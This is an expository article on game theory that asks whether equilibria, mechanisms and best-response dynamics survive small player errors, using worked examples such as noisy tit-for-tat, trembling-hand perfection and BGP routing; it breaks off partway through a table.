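# Robustness of mechanisms and learning dynamics to small mistakes by players

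## What the guarantees assume and how mistakes are modelled

Game theory uses mathematics to study situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. A game consists of players, the actions available to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Mechanism design, a branch of game theory, looks for rules under which self-interested players will produce a desired result. Both have produced many guarantees, such as that people will report truthfully under certain rules or that play will settle down under a certain procedure. Almost all of these guarantees assume that each player always picks the action with the highest payoff given what the others do. Real players occasionally make mistakes, and even very rare mistakes can undo a guarantee completely or barely affect it, depending on the game and the kind of mistake assumed.

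### Tit-for-tat with rare slips

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard illustration. Two players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. When the same two people play repeatedly, a player can base her move on earlier rounds. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both early computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised. Two players who use it and never make a mistake cooperate in every round and each earn 3 a round.

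Now suppose that in every round each player, independently, does the opposite of what she intended with probability p. Write a round as a pair of moves, first player's move first. After CD the players intend DC, since each copies the other. They both carry out that intention with probability (1−p)², exactly one given player slips with probability p(1−p), and both slip with probability p². The same reasoning for all four pairs gives the chance of moving from any round (rows) to any next round (columns):

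| | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | (1−p)² | p(1−p) | p(1−p) | p² |
| CD | p(1−p) | p² | (1−p)² | p(1−p) |
| DC | p(1−p) | (1−p)² | p² | p(1−p) |
| DD | p² | p(1−p) | p(1−p) | (1−p)² |

Every row and column of this table sums to one, which makes it doubly stochastic. If the four pairs are equally likely in one round, each has probability ¼ times its column sum in the next, which is ¼ again. Because every entry is positive when p lies strictly between zero and one, the process converges to this even split from any starting point. The long-run average payoff is therefore (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 for every p in that range. *Chaos and unpredictability in evolution of cooperation in continuous time* (You, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) derives the same equal probabilities for any such error rate. Two players who chose their moves by tossing fair coins would get the same average payoff,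 a point that *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) traces to the economist Per Molander.

The value of p controls how quickly the expected payoff approaches its long-run value. One slip turns mutual cooperation into a feud in which the players take turns defecting. The next slip ends the feud and is equally likely to lead to mutual defection or mutual cooperation. A player cooperates in round t with probability ½(1 + (1−2p)^t), so with p = 0.001 the expected payoff is still about 2.90 in round 100, falls to 2.38 by round 1,000 and is practically 2.25 by round 5,000. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes the general case, in which two deterministic strategies with finite memory end up in a loop, errors at a small rate e knock them out of it on a time scale of 1/e, and the long-run frequencies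 do not depend on the starting point.

If the number of rounds is fixed, the average payoff returns to 3 as p goes to zero. If p is fixed instead, the average payoff goes to 2.25 as the number of rounds goes to infinity, and making p smaller afterwards does not change that limit. A reader therefore needs to know which limit was taken first to interpret a claim that small mistakes are harmless.

Other strategies cope far better with the same noise. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that tit-for-tat collapses at arbitrarily low noise and that forgiving some defections unconditionally repairs it. His formula, as printed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a forgiveness rate of one third for the payoffs used here. (The entry's text says 25 percent, which does not follow from the formula; Grim also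 gives one third.) At p = 0.01, two such players average about 2.97 a round. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, add two more remedies. One is contrition, where a player who knows she defected by accident makes up for it. The other is Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. After a slip, two Pavlov players both defect for one round and then return to cooperation. By the formulas of You and colleagues, they cooperate with each other in 96 percent of rounds at a one percent error rate, which is worth about 2.95 a round. The effect of noise therefore depends much more on how the players respond to an error than on the error rate alone.

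### Equilibrium and dominance

A best response is an action that gives a player the highest expected payoff given what the others do. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response to both cooperation (5 instead of 3) and defection (1 instead of 0). An action is strictly dominant if it does better than every alternative whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium consists of one strategy for each player, with each strategy a best response to the others. Mutual defection is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that any player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff (here, 0 instead of 1).

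Many equilibria are not strict. Suppose two partners both want a project that goes ahead only if both vote yes. Voting yes is weakly dominant, since it helps if the other partner votes yes and makes no difference if the other votes no. Both voting no is still a Nash equilibrium, because neither partner can make the project go ahead by switching alone. But even the smallest chance that the other partner votes yes by accident makes yes the only best response. In a strict equilibrium of a game with finitely many players and actions, each player's action stays her best response as long as the others' error probability remains below some positive threshold, which depends on the payoffs and can be tiny.

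Two error-free tit-for-tat players are also in Nash equilibrium, provided they care enough about future rounds. The equilibrium is not strict, because an unconditional cooperator earns just as much against tit-for-tat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that after a single stray defection, the victim would do better to keep cooperating than to retaliate as tit-for-tat prescribes. Nash equilibrium does not constrain behaviour in situations that never arise when everyone plays as intended, but mistakes can create those situations.

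### Mechanisms and learning dynamics

A mechanism is a set of rules, chosen by a designer, that turn players' messages or actions into an outcome. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (Nobel Prize, 2007) gives the example of Erika, who owns a piano, and Peter, who may want it. Each announces a price at the same time, and if Peter's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. A mechanism is incentive compatible if no player gains by departing from the behaviour it prescribes, provided the others follow it. The piano mechanism is not incentive compatible if it tells players to announce what the piano is worth to them. If Erika values the piano at 400 and Peter announces 800, she gets 600 by telling the truth and 650 by claiming 500. She risks losing the sale if Peter bids between 400 and 500, but for a slight exaggeration the risk is small and the forgone profit even smaller.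 Mistakes violate the condition that the other players follow the prescribed behaviour.

Implementation is more ambitious. There the designer wants a mechanism whose equilibrium outcomes are exactly those that a given choice rule selects, with no bad equilibria left over. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, works through a case with two energy consumers and an energy authority. In state 1 of the world Alice ranks gas first, then oil, coal and nuclear power, while Bob ranks nuclear first, then oil, coal and gas. In state 2 Alice's order is nuclear, gas, coal, oil and Bob's is oil, gas, coal, nuclear. The authority wants a source that is first or second on both lists, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2, but only Alice and Bob know the state. Asking them does not work, since Alice prefers gas to oil in both states and Bob prefers oil to gas in both. The authority can instead let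 them play this game:

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Top | oil | coal |
| Alice: Bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Left is strictly dominant for Bob, and Alice's best response to Left is Top, so the only equilibrium yields oil. In state 2, Bottom is strictly dominant for Alice, and Bob's best response is Right, which yields gas. The mechanism implements the authority's rule without the authority learning the state.

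Neither definition covers how players find an equilibrium. A learning dynamic is a rule by which players revise their play over repeated rounds, and the schedule is the order in which they revise. Suppose two friends want to be in the same café, but start in different ones. Whenever one of them revises, they go to the café where the other was last. They meet at the next step if only one revises at a time, but swap places forever if both revise every time. *Imperfect best-response mechanisms* (Ferraioli and Penna, 2012) uses a coordination game of this kind to show that the schedule alone can determine whether best responding converges, even when no one makes a mistake.

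### Five models of a mistake

Theorists model mistakes in at least five ways, and Maskin's mechanism in state 1 shows that the choice matters. Suppose each player values the four energy sources at 3, 2, 1 and 0, from favourite to least favourite, except that Alice values her favourite, gas, at some larger amount G. If Bob plays Right by mistake with probability p, Alice gets 2 − p on average from Top and pG from Bottom, so she prefers Top as long as p is below 2/(G + 1). For G = 99 that threshold is 2 percent. The equilibrium analysis above used only her ranking of the four sources, which is the same for every such G.

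The first model uses trembles, which are unintended actions played with a small probability that the theorist then takes to zero. Alice's choice of Top passes this test for every G, because p eventually falls below the threshold. Trembles go back to Reinhard Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, which dealt with equilibria that prescribe odd behaviour in parts of a game that play never reaches. Equilibria that pass his test are now called trembling-hand perfect. A player might allow only for the others' trembles, or also for her own future ones. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, find it odd for a player to ignore her own when mistakes are possible at all.

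If the error rate p is fixed at 0.03 and G = 99, Alice abandons Top. Ferraioli and Penna use a version of this fixed-rate model in which a player who moves fails to best respond with probability at most p. The errors are otherwise unrestricted and may depend on the whole history of play.

A more pessimistic approach drops probabilities and allows for faulty players, who may behave in any way. *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) supposes that at most k players are faulty and that nobody knows which ones, exactly how many, or what they will do. Each non-faulty player must have an action that is optimal against the other non-faulty players, whoever the faulty players are and whatever they do. If Bob may be faulty, Top fails this requirement for every G, because Alice would want gas rather than coal if he played Right. *Fault tolerance in large games* notes that Nash equilibrium does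 not generally protect against such faults, but finds that games with many players tolerate them better.

Errors may also become rarer as they reduce the player's payoff more. Under the logit rule, a player picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected payoff), where β, the precision, is zero for random play and grows as play approaches best response. Playing Right lowers Bob's payoff by 1 when Alice plays Top and by 3 when she plays Bottom. At β = 3 he errs 4.7 percent of the time in the first case and about 0.012 percent in the second. For G = 99, Alice then has no stable pure choice. If she plays Top, Bob errs often enough to make Bottom better for her, but if she plays Bottom, he errs so rarely that Top is better. If she best responds, play settles only when she randomises, choosing Top about 85 percent of the time. In the usual case where every player's choices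 are noisy, economists call such a resting point a quantal response equilibrium. The logit rule also fits within the fixed-rate model if the fixed rate is treated as an upper bound. Ferraioli and Penna note that with whole-number payoffs and m actions, the logit error rate is at most (m−1)/(m−1+e^β).

In the fifth model, the theorist measures only regret and does not model individual mistakes. Regret is how much more a player would have earned over all rounds with the best single fixed action. If Bob plays Left for 1,000 rounds and Alice plays Bottom in ten of them, losing 2 each time, her regret is 20, whatever caused the ten lapses. A regret bound is an upper limit on that total, usually low enough that regret per round shrinks towards zero. The calculation assumes that the other player's moves would have stayed the same. Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate throughout therefore each have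 a regret of 2 per round, because defecting against constant cooperation would have earned 5 per round, even though the other player would actually have retaliated.

### Three questions about the damage

People who say that a mechanism is robust to mistakes may mean that the player who errs does not suffer much, that nobody else now wants to deviate, or that the outcome for the group stays the same. A mechanism can meet one of these conditions and fail another, as the game between Alice and Bob shows. Suppose G = 99 and Alice knows that Bob errs 3 percent of the time. Each mistake lowers Bob's payoff, because Left is strictly dominant for him. But Alice now prefers Bottom, so the usual outcome is nuclear power, Bob's favourite, and his expected payoff rises from 2 to 2.91. The authority, which wanted oil, never gets it. If Bob erred only 1 percent of the time, Alice would stay with Top and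 the authority would get oil 99 percent of the time.

Between two tit-for-tat players, the long-run results are bad on all three counts, though the temptation to deviate is unusual because it is toward more cooperation. At p = 0.01, a player who always meant to cooperate would earn about 2.96 against tit-for-tat, compared with 2.25 for playing tit-for-tat. In the partners' vote, mistakes help. When both partners are voting no, a mistaken yes does not hurt the partner who casts it, and the chance of such a mistake gives the other partner a reason to vote yes, so they can end up with the project they both want.

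Ferraioli and Penna prove separate negative results on the second and third questions. In one of their games, a player's occasional errors make it profitable for another player to depart from the protocol on purpose. In another game, players depart from the protocol only by mistake, with a probability exponentially small in the number of players, but under an unfavourable schedule they have only a small chance of ever reaching the equilibrium.

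## Mistakes whose probability goes to zero

Selten proposed keeping a Nash equilibrium only if the players still want to follow it when each of them has a tiny chance of playing any action by mistake. The test lets this chance go to zero, so the theorist does not need to know how large it is. *The Existence of Perfect Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* argues that an equilibrium that fails the test cannot be a good prediction under any theory that treats mistakes as improbable but possible.

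### Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium

Selten's first attempt, in 1965, excluded equilibria in which players would act against their own interests in a part of the game that play never reaches. He conceded in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* that this did not remove every difficulty and that the word "perfect" had been premature. Game theorists now call the older notion subgame perfection. In the previous section's example, the partners vote simultaneously, so no smaller game starts partway through. Subgame perfection therefore does not exclude the equilibrium in which both vote no, even though any chance of an accidental yes would undo it.

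The newer definition perturbs a game with finitely many players and actions by requiring every player to choose every action with at least some small positive probability. Players may distribute the remaining probability as they like. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, or perfect equilibrium, of the original game is a limit of Nash equilibria of the perturbed games as the minimum probabilities go to zero.

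Selten also proved that perfection has an equivalent definition that is easier to apply by hand. *Stability and Perfection in Constrained Weighted Network Games* (Fixary, Castera and Laraki, 2026) restates it. A profile is perfect if there is a sequence of profiles converging to it in which every action has positive probability, and each player's original strategy is a best response to every profile in the sequence. Every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium, and every perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

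Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives a small example in which both players receive the same payoff:

| | Column player: c | Column player: d |
|---|---|---|
| Row player: a | 1 | 0 |
| Row player: b | 1 | 1 |

The game has three equilibria without randomisation, (a, c), (b, c) and (b, d), and each gives both players a payoff of 1. At (a, c), if the column player means to play c but plays d with probability 0.01, the row player gets 0.99 on average from a and 1 from b, so she switches to b. At (b, d), if the row player plays a by mistake with probability 0.01, the column player gets 0.99 on average from d and 1 from c, so he switches to c. Only (b, c) survives such mistakes, because b gives the row player 1 whatever the column player does, and c gives the column player 1 whatever the row player does. The result is the same if the probability of a mistake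 is one in a million.

But the row player gains only 0.01 in expected payoff by switching away from a, the same as the probability of a tremble. Selten's players occasionally make mistakes but otherwise respond to arbitrarily small differences in expected payoff. Players who ignore differences of 0.01 would stay at (a, c).

In this game the test removes exactly the equilibria that use a weakly dominated action. *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* (2026) notes that the same holds in all two-player games, where the perfect equilibria are the Nash equilibria in which neither player uses a dominated strategy. In games with several stages, a player who might make mistakes at her own later moves can have reason to choose a dominated plan that protects her against them. Blume and Meier thus note that perfect equilibria avoid dominated strategies in a payoff table,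 but not always when Selten's test applies to each move separately.

### Proper equilibrium and sequential equilibrium

Roger Myerson found in 1978 that adding a useless action to a game can make a bad equilibrium perfect. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, discuss his example, and a close variant fits the partners' vote. Give each partner a third option, walking out, which hurts them both:

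| | Yes | No | Walk out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| No | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| Walk out | −9 | −7 | −10 |

The equilibrium in which both partners vote no becomes perfect once they can also walk out, even though walking out always pays less than voting no. Suppose each partner means to vote no but slips to each of the other two actions with probability 0.01. Voting yes then pays 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, and voting no pays −0.07. If each slip has probability ε instead, the payoffs are −8ε and −7ε, so voting no remains the best response as ε goes to zero.

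Myerson's remedy was to make more harmful mistakes far rarer. In an ε-proper equilibrium, every action has positive probability, and whenever one action gives a player a lower expected payoff than another, the player chooses it at most ε times as often. A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper equilibria as ε goes to zero. If both partners nearly always vote no, voting yes lowers a partner's payoff by almost nothing and walking out lowers it by about 7, so a slip to walking out can be at most ε times as likely as a slip to yes. Voting yes is better than voting no when the other partner is more than twice as likely to slip to yes as to walk out. This is always true for small ε, so the equilibrium in which both vote no is not proper. Every finite game has a proper equilibrium, and all proper equilibria are perfect.

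People's slips may not follow this pattern, since someone who presses the wrong button does not first work out which wrong button would do the least harm. Garrido-Merchán compares properness to a learning program that explores using the logit rule, and perfection to one that explores by picking an action uniformly at random. The comparison with the logit rule is loose, because under that rule the ratio between two probabilities depends on how much the payoffs differ, while properness requires the same factor of ε however small or large the difference is.

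Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, requires each player to have beliefs about what has happened so far at every point where she might have to move, and to act optimally given those beliefs. It uses trembles only to generate reasonable beliefs at points that play should never reach. Pimienta and Shen, in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, combine their own theorem with an earlier one to show that perfect and sequential equilibria coincide in generic games, that is, for all payoffs outside an exceptional set. The original partners' vote belongs to the exceptional set because three of its four outcomes give the same payoffs. In that game, the equilibrium in which both vote no is sequential but not perfect.

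### Some trembles or all trembles

Perfection requires only that some sequence of trembles support the equilibrium. Suppose a guard can watch either the east or the west side door of a building. A guest gets 1 for using the front entrance and 0 for using a side door. The guard gets 0 if the guest comes in through the side door he is not watching, and 1 otherwise. In equilibrium the guest uses the front, so the guard is indifferent between the two side doors. If the guest mistakenly uses the east door 0.6 percent of the time and the west door 0.4 percent, the guard's expected payoff is 0.996 from watching east and 0.994 from watching west. If the two rates are swapped, watching west is better. Both choices are therefore perfect, but they are supported by different patterns of mistakes.

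Akira Okada proposed in 1981 that an equilibrium should survive every sequence of vanishing trembles. No equilibrium in the guard's game does, because the trembles can favour either the east or the west door, and he is pushed to watch whichever door they favour. No single strategy is a limit in both cases. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens responded to such problems in 1986 by testing sets of equilibria instead. A set that contains both of the guard's choices passes, but it leaves open which door he should watch.

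The permitted trembles also reflect what the theorist believes about the players. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, argue that an analyst who is slightly unsure of the payoffs should hesitate to reject an equilibrium if it is the limit of strict equilibria in games arbitrarily close to the one being analysed. How many equilibria this protects depends on which games count as close. If any small change to the payoff table is allowed, every equilibrium without randomisation is such a limit. In the partners' vote, giving each partner a bonus when both vote no makes that equilibrium strict, however small the bonus.

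A two-stage game shows how doubts about what others know can have the same effect. An entrant decides whether to enter a market, and if she does, the incumbent either accommodates or fights. The entrant gets 0 if she stays out, 1 if she enters and the incumbent accommodates, and −1 if she enters and he fights. After entry, the incumbent gets 1 from accommodating and 0 from fighting. In one Nash equilibrium, the entrant stays out because the incumbent threatens to fight. Selten's test rejects this equilibrium because the incumbent would rather accommodate if the entrant entered by mistake.

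Suppose that with probability ε the market is unusual. In that case the incumbent gets 1 from fighting and 0 from accommodating, and the entrant gets 1 from entering even if he fights. Only the entrant knows which market they are in. If she enters only when it is unusual, the incumbent infers from any entry that he should fight, and the prospect of a fight keeps her out of the usual market. For every positive ε, each player would do strictly worse by deviating. A surprising move can therefore make a player nearly certain of something he had thought had a one-in-a-million chance of being true. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if players may be unsure of their own payoffs and learn about them from others' moves, every Nash equilibrium without randomisation can be justified.

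Fewer equilibria survive when the players' doubts are narrower. If each player knows her own payoffs and has no private information about anyone else's, the incumbent knows that accommodating gives a higher payoff, so the threat is no longer credible. Some equilibria that fail subgame perfection still survive, because a player who has departed from the plan once may do so again. More equilibria survive if the players' private information can be correlated. In a three-player example, the third player can secure at least 0 by tossing a coin between two actions, as long as her opponents' mistakes are independent. If she suspects that their mistakes are correlated, she expects at most −0.5 from those actions and takes a safer one. Her choice supports an equilibrium that Selten's test rejects.

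These results weaken the case for rejecting an equilibrium only because it fails a refinement test. The analyst also needs a reason to think that the mistakes and doubts that would support the equilibrium do not occur. This problem does not arise for strict equilibria, which pass all the standard refinements.

### How large a tremble a strict equilibrium tolerates

A short calculation shows how much error a strict equilibrium can take. Let g be the least that any player loses by deviating alone, and let M be the largest difference between any two payoffs the same player can get. Let q be the probability that at least one of the other players errs. With probability 1 − q nobody else errs, and a deviation costs at least g. With probability q somebody does, and a deviation gains at most M. The expected gain from deviating is therefore at most

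qM − (1 − q)g,

which is negative whenever q < g/(g + M).

Suppose g = 1, M = 9 and the game has eleven players. Everyone then sticks to the equilibrium as long as the chance that any of the ten others errs is below 1/10. That chance is at most ten times the individual error rate, so an individual rate below 1 percent suffices, whether or not the mistakes are independent. If they are independent, the exact limit is about 1.05 percent. These limits hold whatever an erring player does. But the tolerable rate falls as the group grows. With 1,001 players and the same payoffs, the equilibrium is guaranteed to hold only for individual rates below 0.01 percent.

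In Maskin's energy game with G = 99, Alice loses 2 by leaving Top and her payoffs span 99. The formula gives a threshold of 2/101, or 1.98 percent, close to the exact value of 2 percent. In other games, the formula's threshold can be far too low. The equilibrium (b, c) in Garrido-Merchán's game is not strict, so g is zero and the formula gives a threshold of zero, even though neither player would leave the equilibrium at any error rate.

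The calculation covers only the incentive to deviate. If eleven players each err independently 1 percent of the time, someone errs in about 10.5 percent of plays, and the outcome can be bad every time. Strict equilibria are also rare in games with several stages, because a player often loses nothing by changing her plan for a situation that the others' play rules out. Perfection covers more games, but it gives no threshold for how small the mistakes must be, which is the first thing to check when the error rate is fixed.

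### When trembles break the rules of the game

Selten's existence theorem relies on each player being able to slip without making anyone else's choice impossible. Fixary and colleagues study networks where this condition fails. People divide limited time or money among their relationships. Any member can weaken a relationship, but strengthening it requires every member's consent. In one example, person 1 has a budget of 1 to divide between links with persons 2 and 3. Persons 1 and 2 want their link as strong as possible, while persons 1 and 3 want theirs as weak as possible. The only stable network gives the first link strength 1 and the second strength 0.

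A tremble must give the second link some positive strength, say 0.01. The first link can then have strength at most 0.99, so the network under test no longer fits within the budget. Because this happens for every tremble, the game has no feasible trembling-hand equilibrium. Fixary and colleagues then drop the requirement that the tested strength stay within the budget after a tremble, and find another small game that still has no trembling-hand equilibrium. In that game, person 1 wants strong links with both persons 2 and 3, and each of them wants a strong link with person 1. Each link would have to use all the budget that the other leaves free after a tremble, and together they would exceed the budget.

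An equilibrium does exist under a third definition, which measures possible deviations against the original network instead of the perturbed one. This requires that payoffs be continuous and that a stronger link always help or always hurt each of its members. Selten's original construction also works under fairly mild conditions if the perturbed game makes everyone leave a little of their budget unspent. His two definitions are equivalent in ordinary finite games, but with shared budgets the choice between them can determine whether an equilibrium exists.

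### Finding and checking a perfect equilibrium

Survival under trembles is a weaker reason to expect an equilibrium if nobody can find it. In two-player games, finding a perfect equilibrium is not much harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* reports that linear programming finds a perfect equilibrium in polynomial time if the game is zero-sum. For two-player games in general, the problem is in PPAD, a class that also contains the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium. There is no known polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD as a whole.

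Finding a proper equilibrium looked harder in games with several stages, because properness ranks all of a player's complete plans by how much payoff they lose, and a player who faces 30 yes-or-no decisions has about a billion plans. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides et al., 2026) shows that an algorithm needs to sort only the 30 decisions in this case, giving the smallest probabilities to the mistakes that lose the most. Suitable probabilities for the billion plans then exist, and the algorithm doesn't have to list them. The paper extends this idea to all multi-stage games written as trees and proves that finding a proper equilibrium in them is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, which settles a question open since 2008. In the broader class of games where each player picks a point from a region bounded by linear constraints,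 finding a proper equilibrium is NP-hard even with two players.

In a potential game, when one player changes her action, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as her payoff. If players take turns improving their payoffs, the potential keeps rising until they reach a Nash equilibrium without randomisation. Anagnostides and colleagues run the same procedure on the perturbed game while leaving the tremble ε as a symbol. Expected payoffs become polynomials in ε, and for small enough ε the algorithm can compare two of them by their constant terms, then by their coefficients on ε if those are equal, and so on. This shows that potential games always have perfect and proper equilibria without randomisation, and that finding one is as hard as finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium of that kind. However, in some games best responding reaches a Nash equilibrium quickly but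 takes exponentially many steps to reach a perfect one, and in others the reverse holds.

When three players share the same payoffs, an algorithm can find a perfect equilibrium by looking for the largest entry in the perturbed payoff table, but deciding whether a given profile is perfect is NP-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues also show that, even with three such players, an equilibrium with small trembles can lie far from every perfect equilibrium unless the trembles are doubly exponentially small. For example, a probability of 1/2^(2^n) is below 10^−77 at n = 8. The limit can therefore be a poor guide to play at any realistic error rate.

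### Designing mechanisms with vanishing mistakes

Perfection can help a designer by removing unwanted equilibria. The partners' vote implements "go ahead" in perfect equilibrium, where only the double yes remains, but not in Nash equilibrium, where the double no is also an equilibrium. Tomas Sjöström's *Implementation in Perfect Equilibria* (1993) shows that, with at least three players and mild conditions on preferences, a designer can implement a very wide range of choice rules in perfect equilibrium, including rules that no mechanism implements in Nash equilibrium. The designer then depends on the refinement being right. If each partner gets a cent's worth of satisfaction from a double no, the unwanted equilibrium is strict and no refinement based on small trembles removes it.

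Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, applies the same mathematics to the designer's uncertainty about the participants, with no slips by the participants themselves. A cautious designer might choose a mechanism that maximises her payoff in the worst case, but many mechanisms often tie on that criterion. Suppose three mechanisms earn a seller these profits from three possible types of buyer:

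| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism A | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Mechanism B | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Mechanism C | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Mechanisms A, B and C all guarantee a profit of 2. Kambhampati's designer breaks the tie with an ordered list of beliefs, in which each later belief matters only if the earlier ones leave mechanisms tied. The first belief covers only worst cases. Perfect robustness requires every type to appear somewhere on the list. This rules out C, because A and B never earn less than C and sometimes earn more. Proper robustness also requires types that yield less profit to appear earlier. It selects A because A's second-lowest profit is 3 and B's is 2, even though B could earn 9.

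The effect of proper robustness on efficiency depends on the setting. A monopolist who offers a menu of products to buyers with unknown tastes normally lowers the quality of the products meant for buyers with low valuations, so that buyers with high valuations pay more for the better ones. This reduces profit from the buyers who already bring in the least, so proper robustness rules it out and selects a single, efficient menu. Proper robustness also selects efficient mechanisms in single-item auctions.

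The result reverses when a profit-maximising firm supplies a public good. When many people value the good highly, each knows that the firm would produce it without her, so under an efficient rule the firm cannot charge her more than someone who values it less. Groups with many enthusiasts then yield low revenue and move up the list of beliefs. To earn more from them, the firm makes production less likely in groups with fewer enthusiasts. As the population grows with the cost per person fixed, the firm produces the good with appreciable probability only when nearly everyone values it highly.

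## A fixed error rate in best-response protocols

Trembling-hand perfection takes the error rate to zero, so it does not help a designer decide whether one mistake in a thousand moves is acceptable. Engineers who run a protocol on many machines face this decision because messages get lost or arrive late, and some machines then act on wrong information. They can lower the error rate but rarely eliminate it. For them, whether a rate is small depends on the size of the system and the order in which the players move. In Ferraioli and Penna's 20-player game, fewer than 2 mistakes per 100,000 moves can keep play away from the equilibrium nearly all the time under one order of moves, but the same rate does almost no harm if the players take turns.

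### Solving a game by elimination

A best-response protocol instructs each player to play a best response to the others' current actions whenever her turn comes. She can do this if she knows her own payoffs and those actions, but the rule is short-sighted because it does not account for how the others will react. Noam Nisan, Michael Schapira, Gregory Valiant and Aviv Zohar showed in *Best-Response Mechanisms* (2011) that in a certain class of games, players who follow this rule always reach an equilibrium, and none of them could do better by looking further ahead.

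The class depends on eliminating never-best responses. An action is a never-best response if, whatever the others do, the player has an alternative with a strictly higher payoff, though not necessarily the same alternative each time. Removing such an action can turn other actions into never-best responses. A game is solvable in this sense if repeated removals leave a single combination of actions, which is then the game's only equilibrium without randomisation. Maskin's energy game in state 1 is solved by two removals, first Right for Bob and then Bottom for Alice.

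As Ferraioli and Penna restate the theorem, best responding in a solvable game reaches the equilibrium from any starting point and under any schedule, even if several players move at once. It takes at most ℓ rounds, where ℓ is the smallest number of removals that solves the game and a round is any stretch of play in which everyone moves at least once. The proof takes the removals in order. During the first round, the player with the first action to remove gets a turn, and from then on she never plays that action, because it is never a best response, whatever the others do. The others now face the smaller game, so the second removal happens during the second round, and so on. With n players who have at most m actions each, ℓ is at most n(m − 1).

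Players may not want to follow the instruction even if play converges, so Nisan and his co-authors also require a clear outcome. For each player, there must be some order of removals in which, when she first has to give up an action, the equilibrium is her favourite of the outcomes still possible. The earlier removals happen whatever she does, so deviating can only lead to outcomes she likes no better than the equilibrium.

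The energy game has no clear outcome for Bob, because he has to give up an action first, while all four energy sources are still possible, and he prefers nuclear power to oil. Suppose the authority acts on the final pair of moves and Bob knows that he will move last. He can play Right until Alice responds with Bottom, then switch to Left and get nuclear power. Play would have converged to oil if both had best responded, so Bob gains by deviating.

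### Internet routing as a game

Nisan and his co-authors found several practical protocols in their class, including models of internet congestion control, cost sharing and the pairing of roommates. The most prominent is the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which the internet's separate networks use to find routes to one another. Levin, Schapira and Zohar (2008), in *Interdomain Routing and Games*, model BGP as best responding. Each network repeatedly learns its neighbours' current routes to a destination, picks the neighbour whose route it prefers, and announces its own new route. Messages may arrive late and networks may move in any order, as long as no network stays silent forever.

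For some preferences, this never converges. For example, three networks, A, B and C, each have their own link to the destination. A prefers to go through B, B through C, and C through A, but only if the network they go through uses its own link. If C uses its own link, B goes through C, so A cannot have its preferred route and uses its own link. C then switches to going through A, so B loses its preferred route, and the cycle of changes repeats forever.

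Networking researchers call such a circle of preferences a dispute wheel. Levin and colleagues report earlier proofs that BGP converges to a unique stable set of routes when there is no dispute wheel. Networks that follow the usual commercial pattern, in which customers buy connectivity from providers, have no dispute wheel. *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* (2015) shows that BGP is not guaranteed to converge if a network has more than one stable set of routes, even when nobody makes a mistake. The result also applies to newer variants of BGP that send traffic along several routes at once.

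BGP can fail to be incentive compatible even when there is no dispute wheel. Levin and colleagues prove that a network can sometimes gain by departing from the protocol, even under the usual commercial pattern. They restore incentive compatibility by adding route verification, which lets a network check that a route its neighbour announces is available to that neighbour. With route verification, no group of networks can depart from the protocol and make one member better off without making another member worse off. In the model of Nisan and colleagues, a network's only action is to choose a neighbour, so it cannot announce a route that does not exist.

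### How one slip reaches the last player

Ferraioli and Penna let players in the solvable games make mistakes at a rate of at most p. They build a chain of players numbered 1 to n, each of whom chooses 0 or 1. A player wants to play 1 if everyone with a lower number is playing 1, and 0 otherwise. Player 1 has no one before her, so she always wants to play 1. Removing 0 as an option for player 1, then for player 2, and so on solves the game, and everyone plays 1 in the equilibrium.

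A player who should play 1 plays 0 by mistake with probability p. The opposite mistake, playing 1 when somebody earlier is playing 0, has a much lower probability q. The calculations below set q to zero.

The schedule for two players is 1, 2. For each added player, the old sequence runs twice, with the new player replacing the last move. The schedule is therefore 1, 2, 1, 3 for three players and 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 for four. A complete pass for n players has 2^(n−1) moves and then repeats. The table follows four players who begin at the equilibrium and make one mistake, on the first move.

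| Move | Player | Choice | Actions of players 1, 2, 3, 4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | plays 0 by mistake | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 2 | responds to player 1 with 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1 | returns to 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
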